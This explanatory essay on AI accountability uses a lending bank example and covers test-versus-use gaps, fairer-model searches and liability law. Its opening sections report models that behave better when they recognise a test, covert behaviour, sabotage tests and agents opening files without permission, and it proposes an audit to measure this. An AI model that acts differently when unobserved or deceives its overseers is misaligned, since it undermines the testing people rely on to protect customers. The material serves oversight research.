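The definition doesn't depend on whether the model detects that it is being tested. If the bank's model breaks the rules more often in real use because real files contain scanned receipts, the customers are no better off than if it did so because it had detected the test.

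Suppose the bank finds that its agent opens files without permission in 5 per cent of test cases. Its limit for real use is 10 per cent, so the agent seems to pass comfortably. But other evidence suggests a differential of minus 20 points, meaning that the agent misbehaves less under test. The rate in use is then

*P*ᵤ = *P*ₜ − ED = 5 − (−20) = 25 per cent

which is two and a half times the limit. (Vishwarupe and colleagues invented these figures to illustrate the calculation.) The agent would exceed the limit with any differential below 5 − 10, or minus five points.

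An average score can't show whether an agent behaves differently under test, however many runs go into it. In an audit where half the cases look like tests and half look like real use, one agent might never misbehave in the test-like cases and always misbehave in the others, while a second misbehaves half the time in both. Both agents score 50 per cent, but the first one's rate of misbehaviour is 100 points lower in the test-like cases and the second one's doesn't change. Most benchmarks are even less informative because all their cases look like tests, and a score from such cases alone is compatible with any rate of misbehaviour in real use.

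What the bank may conclude depends on what it wants to claim. Vishwarupe and colleagues sort claims into four kinds.

| Kind of claim | An example from the bank | What the bank can still say |
|---|---|---|
| ED-stable | "The agent is able to open a file without permission," after it did so in a test | The claim stands, though it says nothing about how often this happens in use |
| ED-degraded | "The agent does this in 5 per cent of reviews," when the differential is sizeable or its direction is unknown | A weaker claim, such as a range or a limit in one direction |
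| ED-inverted | "The agent does this in at most 10 per cent of reviews," when the differential is minus 20 points | Nothing reassuring about real use; the result holds only for the test |
| ED-undetermined | Any of these, when nobody can estimate the differential | A provisional claim, with a note of what evidence would settle it |

Detecting a dangerous difference between conduct under test and conduct in use needn't take many runs. By the formula for comparing two separate groups, the bank needs about 430 cases of each kind to detect a rise from 5 per cent under test to 10 per cent in use, and fewer than 50 to detect a rise to 25 per cent. At $2 a transcript, the larger comparison costs about $1,700. Constructing cases that the model treats as real is the difficult part.

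### The steps of the audit

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose an audit called TRACE (Test-Recognition Audit for Claim Evaluation), which an organisation can add to the tests it already runs. The bank could apply it to its file-opening limit as follows.

1. Write down the exact claim, including the behaviour, how to score it, the limit, the model's version and where the bank will use it.
2. Put the same tasks into two settings, one like a test and one like the bank's daily work. Ask people who don't know which is which to sort them, and list the features that give the tests away. If nobody can build a defensible imitation of daily work, stop here and call the claim undetermined.
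3. Collect whatever other evidence of recognition is available, such as remarks in the agent's reasoning or, if the developer allows it, internal readings.
4. Run the same version in both settings, score both in the same way and subtract. Then remove the suspicious features one at a time to see which of them affect the differential.
5. Rewrite the claim so that it goes no further than the evidence, and report it beside the original.

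The second step matters most, because whoever defines ordinary use can influence the answer. Vishwarupe and colleagues warn that if the developer alone defines it, the audit may just approve what the developer already wanted to do. So they want independent auditors or the organisations that will use the model to be able to challenge the definition. The sorting exercise can also miss features that a model responds to but people don't notice.

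A bank is in a better position than most outside testers because it has real files and the real instructions. Anthropic had a similar advantage when it checked whether Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage code. The model never did so in a staged test, but Anthropic acknowledged that the scenario was contrived and that the result might be affected if the model recognised this. Anthropic also reran 9,000 queries that its staff had sent to its coding tool, and flagged no sabotage. If those queries are typical, the 3/*n* bound puts the rate below about 0.03 per cent.

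But most of those queries probably gave the model no reason to sabotage anything, and the test that did give it a reason looked staged. Rerunning past work is therefore a good way to find faults that arise in ordinary work, such as an age penalty, but a poor way to find out what a model does under rare temptation. To test that, the bank could take real files and add a single temptation, such as the password in a shared note, as staff would leave it.

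A test built from an old conversation can also carry traces of the model that originally replied. Li and colleagues had a new model rewrite up to the last nine messages of such conversations, but traces of the original model still affected whether judges thought the conversation was a test. The bank can avoid this by starting each run from the applicant's documents instead of from the middle of an old conversation.

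So far, Vishwarupe and colleagues have applied their method only to incidents that developers had already published. They are cautious about the strongest of these, the work by OpenAI and Apollo, because a test in which researchers suppress a model's awareness of being tested still differs from real use in other ways. They conclude that the training reduced covert behaviour under the reported test conditions, but that this result alone can't establish that it did so in real use.

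### Hospital staff and hand washing

People also behave better when somebody is watching. *Quantification of the Hawthorne Effect in Hand Hygiene Compliance Monitoring* (Srigley and colleagues, 2014) measured this in a hospital. An electronic system counted every use of the soap and hand-rub dispensers in two units and tracked where the hospital's hygiene auditors were. Staff used dispensers within sight of an auditor 3.75 times an hour, compared with 1.48 times for dispensers out of sight at the same moment. The auditors' presence made no significant difference inside patients' rooms.

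A hospital that relied on its auditors would have overestimated how often staff washed their hands in the corridors. This would not mean the nurses were scheming, since seeing an auditor may remind a busy person to do something she already believes in. A model can also behave differently under test for an innocent reason, such as training on examples that looked like tests, but an innocent cause does not reduce the risk to the patient.

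The hospital found the gap only because it also had a less conspicuous way of counting. Those counts still can't show whether a particular nurse would have washed her hands with the auditor out of sight, whereas a tester can rerun one of the model's cases with and without a sign that somebody is checking. But the hospital knew what its staff were reacting to, while a model may be reacting to a phrase that nobody thought to remove.

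### Claiming no more than the test supports

An organisation that knows its model may perform better in tests than in use has a duty not to describe test results as if they came from real use. "Our model does not discriminate by age" is too strong a claim if the test used invented applicants. The bank could instead say that it ran 520 pairs of past files through the live system, found an average gap of one point, and can't rule out a gap slightly above three. Kaplan recommends reporting every finding of "no change" this way, as a limit on how large an undetected change could be. Li and colleagues think developers should also publish a measure of how recognisable each benchmark is alongside its results.

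This duty applies even if nobody intends to mislead. A customer who reads that a model "passed its safety tests" will assume that the tests predict how the model will behave in her case. If the bank has good reason to think they may not, repeating the phrase is careless in the same way as quoting a price without mentioning a compulsory fee.

Sometimes an auditor should give no verdict at all. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model, because the model said it was being tested so often that the results were unreliable. The model was Claude Opus 4.6, and *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* names the evaluator as Apollo Research. It complains that such an important failure appeared as little more than a procedural footnote. (In the UK institute's tests the same model rarely mentioned being tested, so the rate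 evidently depends a good deal on the test.)

If financial auditors can't obtain enough evidence about a company's accounts, they issue a disclaimer of opinion to tell investors that they are not vouching for the figures. Auditors of AI systems need the same option, and developers shouldn't present a disclaimer as a clean result or quietly replace the auditor with a less strict one.

An auditor who declines to vouch for a model's good conduct should still report any bad conduct seen in testing. If the agent opened a forbidden file during the test, the auditor knows that it can do so, but not how often it does so in use. Li and colleagues point out that a model may also behave badly in a simulation because it has worked out that its actions there have no consequences, so a test can exaggerate faults as well as hide them.

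### Acting the same when nobody is watching

A developer can also try to fix any gap between a model's conduct under test and its conduct in use. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not anyone is testing or observing it. It also asks Claude to be especially careful before concluding that a situation is unreal, and to consider what its actions would do if the situation were real.

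If a model reliably met this standard, its differential would be zero and every other test result would carry over to use. Testers could then label their tests openly and avoid deceiving the model. They can check whether a model meets the standard by labelling half of a set of cases as tests, leaving the other half unlabelled and comparing the model's conduct. Nayan and colleagues' results suggest adding a third set that the tester describes as real, because any comment on the situation may itself affect the model's conduct.

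Consistency isn't enough for good conduct. A model that penalises older applicants equally in tests and in use meets the standard. The standard also doesn't require a model to ignore obvious signs of a test or keep quiet about them. If a model writes "this looks like an exercise" and then leaves the forbidden file alone, as it would if the file belonged to a real customer, it has done what the developer wanted and given the auditor useful information. Training a model to stop making such remarks would be a mistake, because in Montoya and colleagues' experiment the remarks disappeared but the difference in behaviour remained.

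Requiring people to behave the same way in everything they do, whether or not they are watched, would be oppressive. A loan officer may slouch, grumble or sing when her manager leaves the room, but the bank can reasonably expect consistency only in how she treats applicants. A model at work has little conduct outside its tasks to protect, so the same requirement is much less intrusive.

### Whether a weak test lowers the standard

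If models behave differently under test, their advantage over people in ease of measurement shrinks, which partly supports holding them to the looser standard the bank applies to its officers. The case for testing models more than people rests on tests that find faults cheaply, and in Hand's formula a weaker test is worth less. In the earlier example, testing had a 60 per cent chance of finding a fault and getting it fixed, and was worth $60,000. If models recognise the test and this cuts the chance to 20 per cent, the test is worth $20,000. That still exceeds the $5,000 computing bill, but not the full $60,000 cost once staff time and delay are included.

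The formula also gives the value of a better test. Restoring the chance to 60 per cent would add $40,000 of expected benefit, so the bank should be willing to spend up to that amount on making its cases realistic. When a system can recognise that it is being tested, the duty is therefore to build better cases rather than run more of them.

None of this changes what the bank owes its applicants. A woman whom the model refuses because of her age is wronged equally whether or not a test could have detected it. Similarly, a patient needs staff to have clean hands whether or not an auditor is watching. The 10 per cent limit still applies, but the bank has less reason to believe that the model meets it.

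By Guerrero's reasoning, a bank that tested a model carefully and was misled by the results is less to blame than one that never tested it. But the bank loses much of this excuse if it already knew that the model might behave differently in use, because it was then aware that it didn't know how the model would behave.

Suppose the agent misbehaves in 5 per cent of test cases and the differential could be anywhere from zero to minus 20 points. The rate in use could be from 5 to 25 per cent, so the bank can't say whether the agent meets the limit. It might let the agent draft routine letters while officers handle customers' files, and extend the agent's work as evidence from real use narrows the range. This is safer only if officers open fewer files without permission than the agent does, and the bank may never have measured how often officers do so.

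## Deciding how long to search for a fairer model

Suppose the bank stops renting a language model and trains a scoring model on its own past loans. The scoring model never receives an applicant's age, so a paired test that changes only the age shows no difference in its decisions. Yet the model approves 60 per cent of younger applicants and 50 per cent of older ones, because it relies on facts that vary with age, such as how fast a business is growing. The bank can truthfully say that accurate prediction requires this gap only if no other model predicts repayment as well with a smaller one.

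Often another model does. Training usually involves random choices, such as which past loans the computer learns from and in what order, and a number called the random seed fixes them. If the bank changes the seed and retrains, the new model may make just as many mistakes, but about different people. Researchers call this *model multiplicity*. In the invented example below, 60 of the 100 younger applicants and 50 of the 100 older ones would repay.

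| | First model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Younger applicants approved | 60 | 57 |
| Older applicants approved | 50 | 53 |
| Mistakes about younger applicants | 10 | 11 |
| Mistakes about older applicants | 10 | 9 |
| Total mistakes | 20 | 20 |
| Gap in approvals | 10 points | 4 points |

Each model approves ten people who won't repay and rejects ten who would, so the bank should earn about the same from either. The second model rejects some younger applicants whom the first would have approved. They have reason to be disappointed, but they had no special claim to the first model, which the bank got only because of the random seed.

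The bank can't do this with a branch manager. It would have to train the same person 60 times from the same starting point, compare the 60 resulting managers on the same applications, and keep the fairest.

### Who has to look for the alternative

Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that organisations that develop or use models in lending, housing and employment should have to look for a fairer model before deploying one. Their argument builds on American disparate impact law, which has three steps.

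1. The rejected applicant shows that the lender's practice produces a gap between groups.
2. The lender shows that the practice meets a legitimate business need.
3. The applicant can still win by identifying a *less discriminatory alternative*, another way of deciding that serves the same purpose with a smaller gap.

The third step gives the search to the person least able to do it, since the shop owner has neither the bank's data nor its training software. The bank already compares many versions of a model to find an accurate one, and could record each version's gap with little extra work. Black and colleagues would therefore make a reasonable search part of the second step. They think a lender can't call its model necessary if reasonable effort would have found an equally accurate but fairer one. The applicant could still propose an alternative that the lender had missed.

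They find some support for this in old employment cases. After the Supreme Court recognised disparate impact claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971, several lower courts required employers to show that no acceptable alternative existed. In 1975 the Supreme Court mentioned in passing that the worker could propose one, and that became the standard third step. Black and colleagues argue that the 1975 decision added a way for workers to win without relieving employers of their earlier burden. Other authorities disagree. The federal housing department put the burden on the person suing in 2013, partly because this spared both sides from having to prove a negative.

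Upstart, a company that uses machine learning to assess loans, agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model. The monitor found that the model approved Black applicants less often than white ones, then searched for a fairer model by trying different combinations of inputs and settings. Several alternatives had smaller gaps, and their performance fell within the margin of uncertainty around the original's. But the work took most of two years, and Upstart had changed its model before the monitor could recommend a replacement. Upstart also said that the monitor's approach would make its models unacceptably less accurate. Upstart's own developers could probably have searched faster, but the company and the monitor would still have needed to agree on how close an alternative's accuracy had to be to the original's.

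Some lawyers may object that choosing a model by its effect on racial groups is itself racial discrimination, especially since the Supreme Court struck down affirmative action in university admissions in 2023. Black and colleagues reply that the developer looks at race only when comparing whole models. The chosen model does not treat any applicant differently because of her race.

### When another model is no longer worth its cost

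However many models the bank trains, the next one might be fairer. A rejected applicant can always ask why the bank stopped at 60 instead of 61. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, quote a financial services blogger's complaint that "no constraints or limits on this search have been proposed". They answer it by comparing the cost of one more model with what it can be expected to achieve. If *c* is the cost of training a model and *b* is the value of removing one percentage point of the gap, the bank may stop when

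*b* × (expected reduction in the gap from one more model) ≤ *c*

or, equivalently, when the expected reduction is no more than *c*/*b*. If each model costs $2,000 to train and check, and the bank values each point at $50,000, the threshold is 2,000/50,000, or 0.04 points.

The expected reduction is the chance that the next model is better than the best one so far, multiplied by the average improvement if it is. Early in the search, the next model might have a 30 per cent chance of being better, with an average improvement of two points. The expected reduction of 0.6 points is worth $30,000, and the model costs $2,000, so the bank should continue. Later, the chance might be 4 per cent and the average improvement one point. The expected reduction of 0.04 points is then worth $2,000, the same as the model's cost, and the bank may stop. This is the same kind of comparison as in Hand's formula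 for deciding whether to test at all, but the bank makes it for each model.

Hays and colleagues take *b* as given, but the length of the search depends on it. If the bank decides 20,000 applications a year from older people, one percentage point is 200 people, and $50,000 per point works out to $250 for each of their loans. That looks low when a refusal might close a shop. At $2,500 each, a point is worth $500,000 and the threshold falls to 0.004 points, so the bank must search for longer. A bank that chose its own value could pick one low enough to let it stop early, which is a good reason for a regulator to set a minimum.

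Hays and colleagues suggest that a court can also work backwards from a bank's decision to stop searching. If the bank stops when spending $2,000 on another model would be expected to remove half a point, it evidently values a whole point at less than $4,000, and it would have to defend that figure.

### What the algorithm certifies

The bank doesn't know the chance of finding a better model or how much better it would be. The algorithm that Hays and colleagues propose replaces each unknown with an upper limit. After *t* models (for *t* above 1), the limit on the chance that the next one is better is

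1 − [(*t* − 1)/δ + 1]^(−1/(*t* − 1))

where δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee is wrong, usually 0.05. After 60 models the limit is about 11 per cent. On average, the true chance is much smaller (one in 61, if ties are impossible), but the limit has to hold with 95 per cent confidence whenever the bank decides to stop, even if it watches the results and picks its moment.

The limit on the size of the improvement is cruder because, without further assumptions, the next model could remove the whole remaining gap. If the best of the bank's 60 models has a four-point gap, the expected reduction from training another is therefore at most 11 per cent of four points, or about 0.45 points. The bank keeps training models until this figure falls below its threshold. It can then show a court, with 95 per cent confidence, that one more model wasn't worth training.

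The guarantee depends on several assumptions.

- The bank fixes its training procedure in advance, and each model is an independent result of it. The procedure may choose at random among different types of model and settings, but the bank can't use what it learned from the sixth model to design the seventh.
- Every model meets the bank's business needs. The bank can set a minimum accuracy and discard any model that falls short.
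- The bank measures each gap on a limited sample, so the model that looks best is partly lucky. Hays and colleagues assume that luck contributes at least as much to each new best result as to the one before, which means that real improvements are no larger on average than measured ones.

The certificate also covers only the procedure the bank chose. If the unfairness comes from an input that every version uses, no amount of retraining will change the gap much. The bank would do better to try other inputs or collect more data. Hays and colleagues accept that their method is one part of a larger search, and say that a firm can treat a good result from it as a reason to look elsewhere.

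### Sixty models or a thousand

Hays and colleagues tried the method on public data about mortgages in New York, employment in Alabama, and incomes (a stand-in for lending). They trained three common types of model on samples of 3,000 people, producing 5,000 models for each type and sample, and measured the gap between white people and everyone else. That gap often differed by about 20 percentage points between the fairest and least fair models, while accuracy usually varied by less than five points.

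Most of the benefit came early. After about 60 models, the expected reduction from training one more was only hundredths of a percentage point in every case, and in several cases it was tiny after fewer than ten. A bank with similar data and a threshold of 0.04 points could therefore expect to stop after about 60 models, at a cost of $120,000. Lenders usually have far more data, and Hays and colleagues expect lenders' models to vary less, so retraining might achieve less for them.

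Proving that it is time to stop takes longer. In the experiments, the algorithm typically trained tens more models than necessary, and it did worse on the mortgage data. The problem is severe for the bank because its threshold is low. If its best gap stayed at four points, it would need about 985 models to get the certificate, at a cost of almost $2 million, yet it values removing the entire remaining gap at only $200,000. Cheaper models don't solve this, because the threshold falls with the cost. At $1,000 each, the bank would need about 2,130 models and spend $2.1 million.

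The search needs fewer models if we assume that fairer models get steadily rarer as the gap approaches zero. The average improvement is then at most half the remaining gap, and about 450 models are enough, which still costs $900,000. Hays and colleagues also tried estimating the likely improvement from the results, but this gave no better limits in their experiments.

So comparing cost and benefit is a sensible way for the bank to decide when to stop, but the strict certificate is too demanding when models are expensive. A bank that stopped after 60 models could publish the reduction each had brought and the weaker guarantee of 0.45 points, and let a court judge whether that was reasonable. For small models, the certificate is affordable. Hays and colleagues spent about $0.00004 per model on computing for their experiments, so a bank with similar models could train a thousand for a few cents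 and certify the 0.04-point threshold, although at that price the cost-benefit rule would set a much lower threshold.

### Limits on what a search can find

*Fundamental Limits in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) proves several results that a bank might use to defend a short search. One limits how accurate a model with no gap between groups can be. In the earlier example, a model that made no mistakes would approve 60 younger and 50 older applicants. Closing that gap would take at least ten mistakes, such as refusing ten younger people who would have repaid. A bank whose model makes fewer than ten mistakes therefore can't find an equally accurate one with no gap. But the model in the example makes 20, and Laufer and colleagues think that real models are seldom accurate enough for this limit to matter.

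Laufer and colleagues also prove that it is NP-hard to determine whether a fairer and equally useful model exists, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. A bank can't reasonably be blamed for failing to find the fairest possible model. However, they also give an efficient way to get close when the relevant facts about the population are known, so the hardness result doesn't excuse a bank that never looked for a fairer model.

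Hindsight is a more practical difficulty. After a year, an expert with the bank's records can almost always build a model that would have had a smaller gap among that year's applicants, but the bank couldn't have identified that model beforehand. Laufer and colleagues conclude that courts should judge a search by the data available at the time, though an applicant may still ask whether the bank collected suitable data.

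In their experiments, they repeatedly chose the model with the smallest gap from up to 100, then measured its gap on new people. On the income data, this reduced the gap by 0.6 to 4.5 points, depending on the type of model and how they varied it. On a much smaller German credit dataset, where the gap was small to begin with, they found no significant reduction. Even on the income data, the chosen model was the fairest of its batch on new people only 30 to 73 per cent of the time. The bank's discarded models will therefore often include one that would have been fairer in use, and a court shouldn't treat that alone as evidence of bad faith.

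A smaller gap can also leave people worse off. A lender that earns enough from fees might narrow its gap by lending to more older applicants who can't repay, and stay profitable while those borrowers default. Laufer and colleagues recommend requiring an alternative model to serve borrowers' interests as well as the lender's, and show that this makes the search only slightly harder.

### The law at the end of 2026

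Black and colleagues hoped in 2024 that federal agencies would write the duty to search into their guidance. The agencies have since moved in the opposite direction. An executive order of April 2025 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". That December, the Justice Department removed this liability from its rules under Title VI, which covers organisations that receive federal money, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*. In January 2026, the housing department proposed deleting its own disparate impact rules and leaving the question to the courts (HUD, 2026). *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission had stopped bringing such claims by August.

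The most important change for lenders was the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which states that the main federal law against discrimination in lending doesn't authorise disparate impact claims. The bureau argues that the act's text contains no language about effects, unlike other laws under which the Supreme Court has allowed such claims. The earlier regulation relied on the act's legislative history, including a 1976 Senate report that said courts were free to look at the effects of a lender's practices. The Supreme Court has never decided the question. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says the rule took effect on 21 July 2026 and that it is unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau.

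They may soon have to decide. On 29 October the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers sued to block the rule, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, which Rouzer (2026) wrote for one of the groups representing them. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes it as the second such case. States are resisting too. In September, 14 state attorneys general issued guidance saying that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable in lending, housing and employment, and that they will keep enforcing them, according to *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026).

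A federal agency can stop enforcing a law or change its own rules, but it can't overturn a Supreme Court decision. The Court has allowed disparate impact claims over employment and housing, so employers and mortgage lenders can still face private lawsuits. Georgetown Law's *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* similarly argues that HUD's proposal would leave the protections in place but could make them harder to enforce.

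The shop owner wants a business loan, so her legal position depends on what the test found. If changing her age alone changes the decision, she can still complain of age discrimination under the federal lending law. If she can show only that the model approves fewer older applicants, her federal claim depends on whether the courts reject the bureau's reading, and she may have to rely on state law. The moral case for searching is the same either way. If a bank could narrow the gap by six points for $120,000 without losing accuracy, it would have little justification for refusing the older applicants whom the fairer model would approve.

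### Using the rule for other tests and repairs

The comparison behind the rule can limit almost any duty to test or repair. The certificate applies more narrowly because it requires independent attempts from a fixed procedure, each with a score between known bounds. Hays and colleagues suggest using it to choose a model's settings or the best of many randomly sampled prompts.

The second suggestion would help a bank that rents a language model and can't retrain it. The bank could randomly generate many versions of the model's instructions, discard those that reduce accuracy, and measure the age gap for the rest. At 50 cents a run, testing 520 pairs of files costs $520 per version, so with a point worth $50,000, the threshold is about 0.01 points. But 520 pairs measure a gap only to within about two points, so after a few dozen versions, most of the apparent winner's lead may be due to luck.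 The bank should test the winner again on new files before relying on it.

The formula fits red-teaming less well. It applies if software generates attacks at random from a fixed procedure and somebody scores the harm from each. After 10,000 such attacks, the chance that the next is more harmful than the worst so far is at most about 0.12 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. That limit doesn't cover attackers who adapt, or engineers who learn from each failed repair. Hays and colleagues say that covering this kind of search would probably require new mathematics, so for now red teams and repair teams have to judge for themselves what another attempt would achieve.

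## Recording and reporting results, and the incentive not to look

A bank that searches for a fairer model creates a record of 60 versions, the age gap of each, and the date on which it stopped. A court can use the record to check whether the bank searched properly. But a rejected applicant's lawyer can use it to show that the bank knew about the gap and valued each percentage point at only $50,000. A bank that had never searched would have no such record, so if records make a careful bank easier to sue than a careless one, banks have a reason not to search.

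### What has to be kept

To rerun the shop owner's refusal, an investigator needs the same version of the model, its settings and everything it received, including any text other software extracted from her documents. The bank should also keep the full output and record any changes staff made to it.

Text takes up little space. At 200 kilobytes per decision, 200,000 decisions a year come to 40 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone.

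Keeping the model is harder, because a bank that rents one doesn't hold its weights, the numbers that make it up. Once the developer withdraws an old version, no customer can rerun it. Anthropic promised in *Commitments on Model Deprecation and Preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. That makes a later investigation possible, but the developer still has to load the old version and give the investigator access. The bank could require this in its contract.

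Outside testers also need permission. Some developers' terms of use prohibit the deliberate attacks that a red team makes. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues asked developers to promise not to sue good-faith researchers or close their accounts.

### What the law requires

In Europe, the main change is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive. It covers products, including software, that go on the market after 8 December 2026. Once a claimant presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company fails to disclose it, the court must presume the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The court must make the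 same presumption after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, a rule close to the malfunction doctrine that Ramakrishnan wants in America.

The duty to disclose covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". A company that never ran a test has no results to withhold, so it may avoid the presumption that applies when a defendant withholds evidence. The claimant would have to rely on another presumption, which applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and she would still have to show that a defect was likely.

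Not knowing about a defect helps the company less when it has to defend itself. It can escape liability for a hidden defect by proving that no one could have discovered it with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That defence fails if running 520 pairs of files would have revealed the defect, whether or not the company ran them.

The directive gives an injured person three years to sue, counted from when she knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and who was liable, and normally no more than ten years in all. The EU AI Act requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, so a company that keeps them only for the minimum may have deleted them long before anyone sues. The directive doesn't help the shop owner, because it covers death, injury, and damage to property or private data, and she has lost only a loan.

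Three American states have passed laws about the most advanced models.

| Law | Main duty | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents to the state | Within 15 days of discovery; since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Report critical safety incidents to the state | Within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred; from January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Hire an independent auditor | Every year from January 2028 |

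The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition includes deaths or injuries that result from stolen weights or from loss of control over a model. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A model that deceives its developer to get around its controls counts only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The exception for tests is sensible, because without it a red team would have to file a report every time it elicited such deception.

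If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer has only 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. But both of California's deadlines start when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer with poor monitoring may never have to report it.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) sets New York's deadline. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The governor of Illinois signed that state's law on 6 July 2026, and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that neither of the other states requires a yearly independent audit. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that only the state's attorney general can enforce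 the Illinois law and that private citizens can't sue under it.

### Why a company may prefer not to know

Ramakrishnan argues that liability can discourage developers from investigating their models. Test results may help an injured person prove that the model caused her injury. They may also show that the developer knew of the danger, which can lead a court to award punitive damages on top of compensation. Manufacturers of other dangerous products have the same incentive not to investigate, but regulators usually make them test. Ramakrishnan wrote that AI developers had no comparable regulator. The new state laws fill only part of that gap.

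Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the bank's model has a hidden fault, which would cost customers $5 million. A $5,000 test would find the fault, and repairing it would cost $1 million. If the bank doesn't test, its customers have only a one-in-ten chance of proving the fault and recovering their losses.

| | Bank doesn't test | Bank tests and repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the test | $0 | $5,000 |
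| Expected cost of repair | $0 | $100,000 |
| Expected damages | $50,000 | $0 |
| Bank's total expected cost | $50,000 | $105,000 |
| Expected harm to customers | $500,000 | $0 |

Under Hand's formula the bank should test, because $105,000 of precautions would prevent $500,000 of expected harm. But the bank saves $55,000 by not testing. It also can't safely run the test and ignore the result, because its own records would then prove the customers' case.

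Ramakrishnan thinks making developers pay regardless of fault wouldn't solve this, because evidence that a model caused harm would become even more dangerous to its developer. He gives the example of a developer choosing whether to publish a model's weights for anyone to download. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it can log what users do, and the victims of a cyberattack might use those logs to show that the model helped the attacker. Publishing the weights is riskier for the public but leaves the developer with no such logs. Under negligence law, a court might at least find that choice careless.

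Lawsuits can also encourage testing. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot had encouraged his suicide and that the company had squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly, including for its effects on users' mental health. Both sides treated testing as evidence of care, so a developer that expects to be sued over visible harm has good reason to test. Developers are more tempted not to look for something like an age penalty, which the people it harms can hardly discover for themselves.

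### How mock jurors treated safety calculations

Jurors may punish a company for putting a price on safety. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, summarises two experiments with almost 700 Americans eligible for jury service. They read about a car maker that had not spent $40 million on a different electrical design that would have prevented ten expected deaths. A court had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation. Participants decided whether to add punitive damages and, if so, how much.

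| What the company had done | Share in favour of punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis of costs and risks | 85% | $1 million |
| An analysis valuing each life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| An analysis valuing each life at $3 million, the government's figure | No lower | $10 million |
| An engineer's analysis that the company didn't use | 89% | $3 million |
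| An analysis, with an account of how similar ones had made its cars safer | 76% | $1 million |

The company that valued lives most highly received the largest penalty. Viscusi thinks this happened because jurors took $3 million as a starting point and felt they had to go above it. A bank's memo valuing a percentage point of the age gap at $50,000 might have the same effect.

Real juries have made similar awards. Viscusi, in *Corporate risk analysis*, describes verdicts of $4.8 billion against General Motors and $250 million against Chrysler, in which the companies' own calculations counted against them. A judge later cut the first to about $1.1 billion, and an appeals court overturned the second. Participants in the experiments read only a short account, whereas real jurors hear both sides and deliberate. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, found the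 experimental result unsurprising after the outcry over the Ford Pinto. Ford had rejected an $11 safety change to the car on the basis of such a calculation.

In each of these cases the company had left a danger in place to save money, and jurors may reasonably think it worse to do that knowingly. None of the cases involved a company that looked for a fault, found one and repaired it. Doing no analysis didn't protect the company much either, since 85 per cent of jurors still wanted to punish it. The experiments are therefore better evidence that companies will avoid writing down trade-offs than that they will avoid testing.

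Viscusi believes that car makers stopped writing down their safety studies. After a faulty ignition switch in General Motors cars caused at least 13 deaths, the company's 315-page report on its investigation mentioned no safety studies of the switch. The company had told staff to avoid the word "defect". This fits his view, but a company can have other reasons for silence, such as the cost of a recall.

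### Surgeons who avoided sicker patients

Publishing results can also change whom people are willing to help. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart bypass surgery. New York's rate, adjusted for how ill the patients were, fell from 4.17 per cent in 1989 to 2.45 per cent in 1992, as Hannan and colleagues (1994) reported in *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State*. Better surgery may explain some of the fall, but a surgeon could also improve his figures by turning away patients who were likely to die.

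For *Influence of Cardiac-Surgery Performance Reports on Referral Practices and Access to Care*, Schneider and Epstein (1996) surveyed heart specialists in Pennsylvania, where surgeons' results were published. They found that 63 per cent of the surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients, and 59 per cent of the cardiologists said it was harder to find a surgeon for such patients. In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove and colleagues (2003) compared New York and Pennsylvania, which both published such reports, with other states and concluded that the reports had left sicker patients worse off.

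Suppose a surgeon has 90 ordinary patients with a 2 per cent risk of dying in surgery and ten very ill ones with a 15 per cent risk. If he operates on all of them, he can expect 3.3 deaths. If he refuses the ten, his published death rate falls from 3.3 to 2 per cent. But if four of those ten would die without surgery, his refusals lead to 2.5 more deaths on average. Adjusting the death rate for how ill his patients are is meant to remove his reason to refuse, but he may still have one if he knows about risks that the adjustment misses.

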